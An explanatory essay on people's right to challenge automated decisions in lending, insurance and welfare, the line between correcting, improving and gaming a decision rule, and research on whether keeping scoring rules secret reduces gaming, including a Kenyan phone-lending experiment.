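# Openness to challenge and resistance to gaming in automated decisions

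## What a right to challenge gives people, and how it can be misused

Banks, employers, insurers, welfare offices and online platforms use automated systems to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit, and which posts stay up. The decision rule is the procedure that turns information about a case into an outcome, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it from past data. The decision subject is the person or organisation the decision is about. Contestability means that the people a decision system affects can challenge its decisions effectively. A challenge is any formal attempt to change a decision, through an appeal, a dispute, a complaint or a report about someone else's conduct.

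In 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight principles for ethical AI. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 public submissions that mentioned it. The companies, universities and community groups that wrote them disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals. They also expected people to challenge an algorithm's decision through the same processes they would use to challenge a human's.

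People can misuse this protection. Explaining a refusal helps an applicant whom the system has wronged, but it also helps someone who wants to evade the rule. People can also file appeals in bad faith if the process is open to everyone.

A lender might score every applicant from 0 to 100 and refuse anyone below 60. The score depends on a few figures, including the share of monthly income that goes to existing debts. The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay, but nobody can observe that in advance, so it uses the debt share as a proxy, a measurable feature that takes the place of the quality the decision maker cares about. With each refusal, the lender sends an address for appeals and a counterfactual explanation, which is a reason of the form "had this feature been different, the outcome would have changed". In this case, the lender says it would have approved the loan if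 the applicant's debts had taken up less than 40% of their income. This reveals a point on the decision boundary, the line between the cases a rule accepts and the cases it refuses.

### The parts of the right

To challenge a decision, an applicant needs more than an address for appeals. She needs to be told that the decision exists and that she may object to it. She also needs reasons specific enough to argue with, a chance to submit her own evidence, a forum (in practice, a person who will review the decision), and a remedy if that person agrees with her. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) lists much the same requirements, drawing on earlier work by Lyons and colleagues, and treats notice of the decision and notice of the right to contest it as separate steps. The distinction matters because companies often skip the second. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey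 of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of those who appealed had trouble, often because the platform didn't explain how to start, and some complained that they never got an answer.

The main legal basis for a right to challenge is Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 22 first gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Lyons and colleagues explain that a company may still make such decisions if the person consents or if a contract with that person requires it. In those cases, paragraph 3 requires the company to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express a point of view and "contest the decision". The paragraph does not cover a lender whose staff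 take a real part in each decision. Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, reads paragraph 3 as a due process provision with concrete implications for transparency. This seems right, since people cannot argue with a decision if they know nothing about how it was made.

Article 22(3) leaves nearly everything else open. Legal scholars distinguish a contestation rule, which fixes the deadlines, notice and form of a complaint in advance, from a contestation standard, which establishes the right and leaves the details to whoever runs the process. Article 22(3) looks much more like a standard, so the lender can decide how long people have to appeal and how often they may try. Details like these provide most of the defences against misuse and most of the ways to make the right worthless.

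Guidance fills part of the gap. *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a guide from the European research project PANELFIT, draws on the EU data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines. According to the guide, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds.

Borrowers in the EU now also have more specific rights under Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive (text reproduced by the legal website Lawplayer). These rights apply whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person signs off on the result. Borrowers may demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, express their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the credit decision. The rules have applied since 20 November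 2026 (Leroy, 2026, *Financement automobile*), though not evenly across the Union. In October the European Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its law, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026). The GDPR is also being revised, and member states agreed their position on the amending package in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

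Contestability also matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Because people disagree about values, some researchers propose that a powerful AI should follow the outcome of a fair procedure, in which those affected can object and be heard, instead of a fixed list of values that its designers chose. But if an organised group can capture the procedure, for example by filing more objections than anyone can read, an AI that faithfully follows the outcome will serve that group.

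### Correction, improvement and gaming

Suppose three people apply to the lender. Each earns 3,000 euros a month and, according to the lender's records, pays 1,350 euros a month on debts. The lender refuses all three in identical letters, explaining that their debt payments are 45% of their income and that it would have approved the loan if they were below 40%. A month later, all three return with records showing payments of 1,140 euros a month, or 38% of their income.

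Ruth's file still listed a loan at 210 euros a month that she had finished repaying in the spring, so she sent in the bank's closing statement. Omar was still paying 210 euros a month on his car loan, so he sold the car and paid off the loan. Keith also paid off a loan at 210 euros a month, but he used cash from his brother. He now pays his brother 210 euros a month, which no credit file records.

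Ruth corrected an error and Omar improved his finances, but Keith gamed the rule. Gaming means changing a proxy, or using a challenge process, to get a better outcome without deserving it more. The lender cannot distinguish the three cases, because the figures are identical and a genuine bank document supports each one. Waiting to see who repays will not show who gamed the rule either, because a default may come years later and Keith may well repay.

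The damage is visible only across many borrowers. Suppose that before anyone learned the rule, 4 in 100 borrowers with a debt share of 38% defaulted, compared with 10 in 100 at 45%. If a quarter of the people who now show 38% are, like Keith, really at 45%, the group's default rate rises to 5.5 in 100 (three quarters of 4 plus one quarter of 10), and a debt share of 38% becomes a less reliable sign of low risk.

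Ruth and Omar also need different things from the lender. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates contestability, which looks back and aims to undo a past decision, from recourse, which looks forward and aims at a better decision next time. Recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the two sides are cooperating. Someone who contests a decision suspects that it was wrong, and the company may prefer that she never finds out. The lender's letter serves Omar well but helps Ruth only by luck. In Huang and Grote's own example, a bank refuses a mortgage because a clerical slip, a faulty formula or stale data produced a wrong debt-to-income figure. The applicant can spot the mistake if the explanation happens to concern that figure, and otherwise she probably won't. Huang and Grote suggest the simpler step of showing applicants the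 record and asking them to confirm it. This would let Ruth see her file, as she needs to, and seems to carry little risk of gaming, because Keith would learn very little about the rule from his.

Some cases fit none of the three labels. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, a 2019 law journal article by Cofone and Strandburg, describes people who fool a rule and so get the result its makers ought to have wanted. Suppose a parole algorithm predicts rearrest for any offence, but the policy is to hold only prisoners who are likely to be violent. A prisoner who lies about a drug addiction lowers her predicted risk and goes free, which is the right result if she is not violent. The same goes for applicants for jobs or housing who alter their names to escape a bias that the system learned from past decisions. These people get an outcome as right as Ruth's, but they use deception, which is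 worse than what Keith did, since he forged nothing.

### Four misuses

People can misuse the lender's letters and appeals desk in four ways, and a single filing may serve more than one of them.

Learning the decision rule is often the first step toward other kinds of misuse. Probing means submitting applications, test inputs or challenges in order to learn the rule from the answers. For example, Keith applies with a debt share of 42%, then 39%, and compares the results. Huang and Grote would let decision subjects put their own what-if questions to the model, but they accept that with enough questions somebody could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. They would therefore cap the number of questions, with some regret, because honest challengers need questions too. An applicant who suspects discrimination by race or sex needs three questions to test a change of race, a change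 of sex, and both together, since a model might turn her down only for the combination. If each feature has just one alternative, three suspect features take seven questions and five take 31, so the applicant with the most serious suspicion ends up behaving much like a prober.

Most people would call it cheating to win an undeserved outcome. Cofone and Strandburg think false inputs are a limited threat to automated decisions, because decision makers can rely on verified data or on data from third parties. An appeal weakens that defence because the reviewer has to consider whatever the applicant adds. The scoring system would never have considered an applicant's story about a one-off illness that caused the missed payments, but a reviewer must, and some reviewers will believe it even if it is invented.

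Misuse can harm third parties directly. Suppose a shop owner reports a competitor's account as fraudulent and the lender freezes it while someone checks. The competitor may miss a delivery as a result, even if the lender later rejects the report. The harm can also spread more widely. When applicants who game the system push up the default rate, the lender is likely to raise its threshold or its prices, so applicants who never gamed anything are refused or charged more. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find this kind of strategic behaviour easier, so over time it can widen existing inequalities.

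People can exhaust reviewers with appeals even if every appeal fails. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each file clears fourteen in a seven-hour day, so two hundred appeals filed in one morning would take her nearly three weeks. Ruth's bank statement waits in the same pile. Cofone and Strandburg discuss a similar tactic, in which a drug ring overwhelms searchers by sending many travellers who fit the smuggler's profile but carry no drugs. They judge it too expensive in most settings and hard to imagine in hiring. Their reasoning applies less well to appeals, because an extra courier costs a plane ticket, while an extra appeal takes only a few minutes to file.

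Two proposals meant to help honest challengers make this tactic even easier. Huang and Grote would start a review as soon as the applicant shows a serious possibility of error, which takes much less proof than overturning the decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* goes further and puts the burden on the operator to prove that the decision was fair. Both proposals help Ruth, who has one document and no idea how the score works, but they also mean that a complaint with little evidence can create a lot of work for the lender.

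### The dispute over the word "gaming"

Credit bureaus have long resisted disclosing their scoring methods, arguing that consumers would game them. Cofone and Strandburg reply that this notion of gaming is too broad, because strategic behaviour does social harm only when it makes a proxy less informative about what the decision maker is trying to assess. Keith's arrangement does this, but Omar's sale of his car does not, however calculated it was. Cofone and Strandburg describe disclosure as "a tutorial in good financial behaviour" for people like Omar. They also think people can game an algorithm only under narrow conditions.

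Freyja van den Boom (2026), in *The right to game AI-systems*, defends a right to game opaque systems in fields such as insurance, health and welfare. The right is speculative, meant as a provocation rather than something a court could enforce. The argument starts from the weakness of the official channels. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed a right to an explanation of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, but left the balance against trade secrets to be decided case by case. Van den Boom argues that in practice companies often use the trade secret exception to block meaningful access, and that people who can get neither an explanation nor redress can do little except experiment with the system, test it or subvert it. Van den Boom prefers "gaming" to "contesting" because "contesting" would suggest that a working procedure exists.

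The paper's main example is an imaginary dashboard for drivers whose insurer tracks them. It shows the weight of each factor in the risk score, with hard braking at 35%, driving between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. at 25%, speeding at 20%, high-risk zones at 15% and total mileage at 5%. The driver moves sliders and sees that half as many hard stops would cut the premium by 15%. On most of this example, the two sides disagree mainly about vocabulary. A driver who responds by braking more gently has become a safer driver, and Cofone and Strandburg would not call that gaming. She can also use the dashboard to make an ordinary challenge, by requesting a review of the zone factor, which may penalise people for where they live or work.

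They do disagree about deception. Van den Boom imagines people who may test, deceive or resist a system, but concedes that the right cannot be absolute. For example, policyholders who know the amount below which an insurer does not investigate may inflate a small claim to just under it. To set limits, van den Boom asks whether the stakes are high, whether the system scores or classifies the person, whether there is a public interest in fairness, and whether secrecy serves innovation or hides inequality. None of these questions concerns what the person does to the system, so an inflated claim against a secretive insurer could pass them as easily as an honest test of its prices. Van den Boom adds that the right must give way to societal interests, but that caveat is then the only way to tell the two apart.

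Cofone and Strandburg's test rightly compares the proxy with the quality behind it, but it is hard to apply because decision makers use proxies when they cannot see that quality. The test also takes the decision maker's goal as the measure, and a lender may care about fees as much as about repayment. Their *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) takes up this problem and warns that worries about gaming can mask self-serving behaviour by decision makers. A lender that refuses to explain its scores may be keeping Keith out, or it may be keeping Ruth from finding out that its records are wrong, and outsiders cannot tell which.

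## When hiding a decision rule helps or hurts in theory

A lender may keep its scoring rule secret because it has something to hide, or because a rule is harder to game when applicants don't know it. Over the past decade, computer scientists and economists have found in mathematical models that secrecy often doesn't help a lender that only wants to approve people who will repay and refuse people who won't.

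### The basic game

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe the problem as a game with two moves. The decision maker first publishes a rule, f, which accepts or refuses people based on their features, the facts about them that the rule uses. Each person then decides whether to change some of those features, at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to the person and refusal −1, so someone who would be refused will change their features to be accepted if the change costs less than 2. The decision maker applies f to the resulting features, and the decision is correct if it matches what the person deserved before changing anything.

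Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that knows children from homes with many books tend to do well. If it selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books nobody reads. But the school can foresee this and require more books than it otherwise would. When the cost of a change is just the difference between two prices, such as the price of 50 books and the price of 100, an efficient algorithm can find a rule close to the best possible. For costs in general, even getting close is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. They call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions, but they accept that it may turn out to be necessary in some cases.

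The game treats every change as gaming. Omar, who sold his car to pay off a loan, would look no better than Keith, who moved his debt to his brother. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) also covers models that allow for real improvement like Omar's, but much of the work on hidden rules leaves out such improvement.

Suppose, for example, that credit scores run from 0 to 1, that applicants are spread evenly along the scale, and that only those above 0.60 will repay. Any applicant will use tricks to raise their score by up to 0.10, beyond which the loan isn't worth the trouble. If the lender publishes a threshold of 0.60, everyone from 0.50 upwards gets in, and a tenth of all applicants receive loans they won't repay. If it publishes 0.70 instead, applicants between 0.60 and 0.70 will inflate their scores to 0.70, but those below 0.60 won't find it worth the trouble,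 so the lender lends to exactly the applicants who will repay.

This perfect result depends on a tenth of all applicants inflating their scores to get a loan they deserve. Someone with a score of 0.65 who thinks this is dishonest, or doesn't know how to do it, doesn't get the loan.

### What a wrong guess costs

Now suppose the lender keeps the threshold at 0.70 but hides it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, assume that people still respond, but to the rule they believe in, which they infer from other people's results. They write this believed rule as f̂ ("f-hat"). The expression err(f, f̂) is the share of people the lender misjudges when it uses f and they respond to f̂, and err(f, f) is the share it misjudges when they know the rule. The price of opacity is the difference:

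price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

In the example err(f, f) is zero, so every mistake adds to the price of opacity. If people guess that the threshold is 0.68, those from 0.58 to 0.68 raise their score to 0.68, and those between 0.68 and 0.70 do nothing because they think they are safe. Both groups fall short. The lender wrongly refuses everyone from 0.60 to 0.70, and the price of opacity is 10% of applicants. If people guess 0.72 instead, everyone from 0.62 upwards is accepted, though some make more effort than they needed to. Those between 0.60 and 0.62 give up because 0.72 looks out of reach, so the lender wrongly refuses them and the price is 2%.

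Ghalme and colleagues explain the larger figure by comparing two groups. The true rule and the guess of 0.68 disagree only about scores between 0.68 and 0.70, which is 2% of applicants. The enlargement set contains everyone whose final outcome depends on whether they respond to the true rule or to the guess, and here it is 10%. It is larger because people stop exactly at the threshold they believe in, so a guess that is slightly too low leaves many of them below the real one. A guess of 0.699 would do just as much damage as 0.68. Sensible applicants would leave themselves a margin, so the example overstates the harm, but a margin also takes effort.

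Hiding a rule can turn acceptances into refusals, but not the reverse. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in the enlargement set would be accepted under the published rule and is refused under the hidden one. This is because anyone who gets in on a guess has made a change they were willing to make, and they could have made the same change if they had known the rule.

Whether hiding the rule hurts the lender depends on whose outcomes change. Refusing a qualified applicant is a new mistake, while refusing an unqualified one who would have gamed her way in corrects an old mistake. The lender cannot correct more mistakes than the published rule made. So if hiding the rule changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudged, the lender must make more mistakes overall, and the price of opacity is positive. Suppose a published rule misjudges 3% of people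 and hiding it changes more than 6% of outcomes. At most 3% can be corrections, so more than 3% must be new mistakes.

Hiding the rule can also reduce errors. Suppose a lender never considered gaming and uses a threshold of 0.60, which would wrongly admit 10% of applicants if it were public. If the lender hides the threshold and people guess 0.58, those who game their scores stop at 0.58 and the lender sorts everyone correctly. Secrecy can therefore make up for a lender's failure to plan for gaming, at least while people guess too low. If they guess 0.62, the lender still admits everyone from 0.52 upwards, for an error of 8%.

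So the lender suffers only when it both raises its threshold to allow for gaming and hides it. Ghalme and colleagues call such a lender optimistic, because it expects people to respond as if they knew the rule. But people respond to their guess of the hidden rule, and the lender doesn't know what that guess is. If it knew that everyone was guessing 0.68, it could lower the threshold to 0.68 without telling anyone and cut its mistakes from 10% to 2%.

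Ghalme and colleagues also tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They treated the platform's risk scores as correct and simulated how applicants would change features such as card use and credit enquiries. Each simulated applicant inferred the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples, far more than most real applicants could collect, it still lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

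Hiding the rule hurt some users more than others. When samples were small, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy users whom the published rule would have accepted. Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's data on users' connections to simulate what individual users would learn from their contacts. In one simulation, a woman would have got a loan with her true figures, but she misjudged the rule because nearly all her contacts had failed to get loans, and she lost the loan by altering her figures.

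These results are relevant to capable adversaries. A skilled gamer will usually guess the rule more accurately than an honest applicant who borrows once in ten years. If he guesses it exactly, he gets the same decision whether the rule is hidden or published, and secrecy adds errors only for people who know less than he does.

### Rules that change over time

Lenders revise their rules as they learn who repays. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model a decision maker that judges people one after another and may change the rule each time. People cannot see the current rule, but they know the earlier ones, as students know last year's cut-off scores. They respond to a weighted average of those earlier rules.

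The weights depend on γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that describes how long people's memories are. Each past rule counts γ times as much as the rule that came after it. When γ is close to 0, people look almost only at the latest rule, and when it is close to 1, old rules count almost as much as new ones. The result also depends on k_in, the largest number of different profiles that people can disguise as a single profile. If applicants with 30 different credit histories can all make their files look identical, k_in is at least 30.

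Shao and colleagues compare mistake bounds. A mistake bound is the number of errors a decision maker is guaranteed not to exceed, no matter who turns up or in what order. They find that hiding the rule multiplies this bound by 1/(1−γ) or by k_in, depending on the case. The first factor is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Their algorithm guarantees a bound with both factors and a smaller logarithmic one.

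Because people remember old rules, they keep responding to them after the rules change. Even after the decision maker has found the right rule, it may have to use that rule for about 1/(1−γ) rounds before people adjust, and it can keep making mistakes until then.

The factor k_in reflects lost information. People who know the rule don't change their features when they can see that no change would help. If the decision maker wrongly refuses one of them, it still sees the true features of a qualified person. People who have to guess the rule may change their features anyway. If 30 different profiles end up looking the same, the decision maker learns that it was wrong about one of them but can't tell which.

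These are worst cases, and an ordinary lender might lose much less. The proofs also assume that the decision maker doesn't randomise and that some available rule would make no mistakes if people knew it.

### Models in which secrecy helps

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, instead measure the "price of transparency", which is the decision maker's error when the rule is public divided by its error when the rule is secret. In their model, people report the truth when the rule is secret but distort their reports when it is public. The decision maker knows roughly how much they distort them and corrects for this as well as it can.

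The price depends on how much people want to mislead and how finely the decision maker sorts them. If the amount by which people want to distort their quality varies as much as their true quality but is unrelated to it, the paper's formula gives a price of about 1.5 for sorting into two groups and about 3.1 for four. The price rises because finer sorting depends more on accurate reports.

Transparency can never do better than secrecy on this measure, because Akyol and colleagues assume that people who don't know the rule make no attempt to influence it. That assumption is hard to believe for credit scores, since there is so much advice online about how to raise them. It may be true of a feature that nobody suspects is used. For example, parents won't buy extra books if they don't know that anyone counts them.

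Economists have a stronger argument for secrecy, which allows for people changing their behaviour in response to the rule. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they could not know which part the examiners would test. In their model, an employer wants a worker to divide his effort fairly evenly between two tasks, but the worker finds one easier and only he knows which. If the employer publishes a simple formula for how much it pays for each task, the worker concentrates on the easier one. Offering him a choice of formulas doesn't solve the problem.

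The employer can do better by announcing two formulas, each favouring a different task, and promising to choose between them at random. When the worker decides how to work, he doesn't know which formula will apply. If he dislikes risk, he protects himself by working on both tasks.

The worker also has to be paid for bearing that risk, so the random scheme doesn't always make sense. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent formula is better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if balanced effort isn't valuable enough. The random scheme is better if the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other. It is also better if the worker strongly dislikes risk and luck has little effect on measured results, or if luck affects both tasks in much the same way.

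Only part of this applies to lending. The employer gets useful work from a worker who hedges, but a lender gains nothing when an applicant inflates two figures instead of one, and nobody pays the applicant for the extra risk.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, apply a similar idea to strategic classification. The decision maker publishes a list of possible rules but doesn't say which one it will use. For example, a firm may announce that its interview will cover either problem solving or algorithms, but not both. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people are very cautious and make a change only if it would get them past every rule on the list.

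In one test on artificial data, a rule designed without gaming in mind made 62.9% of decisions correctly, and a published rule that allowed for gaming made 88.4%. A list of two rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and a list of three to 99.2%. Qualified people also needed less effort under the list of three than under the single published rule, though in another test this effort fell and then rose as the list grew longer. Hiding only the threshold does much less. It can discourage some gaming, but it cannot raise accuracy above what the best rule could achieve if nobody gamed it.

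A decision maker could abuse this method by listing a rule together with its exact opposite, so that no change would be safe and nobody would attempt one. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore let a regulator restrict the list, for instance by limiting its length or requiring every rule on it to resemble the real one. The more serious weakness is that the method assumes gamers are extremely cautious. A gamer who doesn't mind losing can prepare for one rule and hope it is the real one.

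### Rules with a lottery in them

The decision itself can also be partly random. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and have a test result of 2, and the rest are unqualified and have a 1. Turning a 1 into a 2 takes effort equal to half the value of being accepted. A fixed rule can get only half the decisions right, because if it accepts applicants with a 2, everyone with a 1 will turn it into a 2. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) proposes accepting everyone with a 2 and tossing a coin for everyone with a 1. Cheating would then raise a person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, a gain that only matches the effort, so nobody cheats. The rule is right about all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones, or 75% of applicants.

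The lender could similarly use a lottery in which the chance of approval rises steadily from zero at a score of 0.55 to 100% at 0.65. If every step of inflation costs the same, and raising a score by the full 0.10 costs as much as the loan is worth to the applicant, inflating a score never brings more than it costs. The lottery misjudges 2.5% of applicants, half of whom are qualified people the lender refuses. The published threshold of 0.70 misjudged nobody, but it made a tenth of all applicants waste, on average, half the value of a loan. If one wrong decision is as bad as wasting the value of one loan, the lottery does 2.5 units of damage per 100 applicants and the threshold does 5.

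Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste. They prove that, under a broad class of assumptions about how much effort changes take, a rule that gives nobody a reason to change anything can achieve the highest possible efficiency. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider accuracy alone and show that the best randomised rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one and is sometimes more accurate.

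Braverman and Garg acknowledge that applicants with identical features may be legally entitled to identical outcomes, and Podimata warns that randomised rules can be legally problematic. Such rules also fit badly with a right to challenge. An applicant with a score of 0.62 would have a 70% chance of approval. If she loses the draw, there is no error for her to find, and she may know someone with the same score who got the loan. If every appeal leads to a new draw, she has reason to keep appealing, and so do people who don't deserve the loan. Applying to more lenders also improves the odds. Someone with a score of 0.57 has a 20% chance at one lender, but a 67% chance of at least one approval from five lenders that use the same lottery independently.

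The lender would also be tempted to break its promise. Once nobody is inflating their score because of the lottery, the lender could get every decision right by secretly applying a threshold of 0.60. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed one. Applicants who expect the lender to cheat will start inflating their scores again, so somebody would have to check the draws.

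Braverman and Garg suggest blurring the information instead, for example by limiting what the decision maker may see. In some cases a fixed rule is more accurate with blurred data than with exact data, because blurring makes gaming less worthwhile. It can also make the rule equally accurate for groups that find gaming easier and groups that find it harder. A regulator could probably enforce a limit on data more easily than a promise to draw lots.

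When a decision maker draws its rule at random, the timing of the draw also matters. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) study a decision maker that faces a long line of people, chosen by an adversary to cause as many mistakes as possible. If the decision maker draws its rule after each person has responded, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the length of the line. If it draws the rule beforehand and shows it to the person, the excess per person shrinks towards zero as the line grows. The adversary has to choose the next person before the draw, so it can't tailor that choice to the rule drawn, while the person being judged knows exactly where the boundary is. This seems easier to defend to a court than a hidden draw, although two identical people who apply on different days may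 still get different answers.

### Which assumptions matter most

Podimata notes that no model of partly hidden rules has become standard. The models differ most in their assumptions about what people do when they don't know the rule. If people do nothing, secrecy does not hurt the decision maker. If they guess, the value of secrecy depends on how well they guess and on whether the decision maker has already adjusted its rule to allow for gaming. Field evidence can help answer these empirical questions.

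Attitudes to risk matter almost as much. The results of Ederer and colleagues, like those of Hikri and Rosenfeld, depend on people being risk-averse. This may describe someone who applies for one mortgage, but it poorly describes a repeat filer, who can send in a hundred applications, lose most of them and learn from the results. Uncertainty could therefore deter honest people more than the adversaries it is meant to deter.

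The models also differ in whose losses they count. According to *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a paper on simulated ride-hailing drivers, Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that disclosing an algorithm often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users. Publishing a rule may make it more accurate while forcing everyone to work harder to satisfy it, as the threshold of 0.70 does.

Most of these models also assume that the decision maker wants to be accurate. Cofone and Strandburg warn that this isn't always true. A lender that wrongly refuses a tenth of its applicants loses good customers, so it has some reason to publish its threshold. But a welfare office with a tight budget saves money on every wrongful refusal, so it may be happy to keep its threshold hidden.

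## What happens in practice when rules are hidden or disclosed

A lender deciding how much of its rule to reveal can first ask which parts people would game if they knew them. Cofone and Strandburg set out conditions for determining this, and the answer often differs between features.

### When disclosing a feature does harm

Disclosing a feature leads to harmful gaming only if three things are true. The feature must be a rough indicator of the quality the decision maker cares about. People must be able to change it, and the better decision must be worth the effort or expense. And the change must lead to wrong decisions because it doesn't make people more deserving.

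Suppose the lender's score uses the time of day when the applicant fills in the form, any missed payments in the past two years, and the debt share. The lender added the time of day because people who applied after midnight had defaulted more often. That connection is loose, and anyone can wait until morning to apply without becoming a safer borrower. If the lender discloses that it uses the time of day, that feature becomes useless.

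Missed payments, by contrast, are a good predictor of whether someone will repay. Other banks report them, and the only ordinary way to improve the record is to pay on time for two years. An applicant who does that because she read the lender's criteria has still become a better risk. The debt share falls between the two, since Omar reduced his debts and Keith only hid one. The lender could make Keith's trick harder by asking for bank statements, which would show the monthly payments to his brother.

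Cofone and Strandburg add that gaming a complex model may require changing many features together, which is much harder than changing one. Some features are also so obviously relevant that applicants learn little when they are disclosed. Cofone and Strandburg point to Canadian banks, whose mortgage criteria have been public since 2008. They say they see no gaming there because income, employment and savings are hard to fake, but they offer no measurements to support this.

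The test also shows why a decision maker's warnings about gaming need checking. A lender that judges people by the time of day is right that disclosure would ruin its rule, but it also has an embarrassing rule to hide. Such warnings are therefore most believable when the rule is worst. Cofone and Strandburg's remedy is often to use a better proxy. In their example, a software company screens job applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, which anyone can buy. If it used grades in software engineering courses instead, it could publish the criterion and might encourage people to study.

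### The Kenyan phone experiment

The most direct evidence on the downside of disclosure comes from Kenya, where apps lend small sums based on how people use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners recruited in Nairobi. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 facts about their phone use, such as how many calls they made. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people through weekly challenges.

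In the first stage, the researchers paid people for single behaviours, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to find out how easily people could change each one. In their model, changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a person ½cd², where c measures how hard that behaviour is to change. If a rule pays β for each action, the person gains βd − ½cd², which is largest when d = β/c. With money measured in cents, they estimated c at about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so a reward of one cent per action should produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.

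In the second stage, the app guessed something about each participant, such as whether she had a high income, and paid her more if her phone use fitted that description. Payments ranged from 50 to 1,000 shillings, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). The researchers randomly chose which participants were shown the rule. Those who weren't shown it knew only what the app was guessing and, roughly, what kinds of data it used. The others saw the formula and could move sliders to calculate their earnings. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

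The researchers also varied the type of rule. They fitted an ordinary rule to how people used their phones when they had no reason to change anything. They used the estimated costs to design a manipulation-resistant rule, meant to be accurate after people had responded to it. For income, the ordinary rule deducted about 0.4 shillings per text sent. According to the model, that was enough to make people send 11 fewer texts a week, while the resistant rule's deduction of about 0.1 shillings was enough to make them send three fewer.

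The table gives the root mean squared error for all the challenges together, which is the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid with accurate information about them.

| | Rule hidden | Rule revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-resistant rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the ordinary rule raised the error by 23%. Switching to the resistant rule and revealing it raised the error by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13, although the margin of error runs from about 1% to 18%. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported an increase of about 8% for the same switch. If a decision maker already used the resistant rule in secret, revealing it would raise the error by about 11%.

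People who couldn't see the rule mostly guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. Wrong guesses like these cause the price of opacity. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that even people who saw the rule varied widely in their responses, and warns that rules designed for perfectly strategic people can do serious harm when some people aren't. The published threshold of 0.70 in the earlier lending example has this flaw.

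A real lender might lose less than these figures suggest. The phone data explained less than 3% of the differences in people's incomes, so the rules relied on the kind of loose proxies that Cofone and Strandburg expect people to game. According to the appendix, the researchers favoured challenges in which the two types of rule differed, and these tend to be more sensitive to manipulation. The rules had at most three features so that people could read them on a small screen, and few lenders would supply a calculator.

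Secrecy confused most participants in the experiment, but they had only a week for each challenge and could win no more than about $10. A professional has more time and more to gain. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a scammer who spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, worked out its hidden rule, and took $30,000 in one day.

### Secrecy in welfare-fraud scoring

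Governments often defend secrecy in fraud detection. In 2014, the Dutch government began using a system called SyRI to cross-reference personal data from different public databases. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) describes it as a search for "unlikely citizen profiles" that called for investigation. SyRI could put people under suspicion, though it didn't stop anyone's benefits by itself. The authorities did not have to tell people that the system had flagged them.

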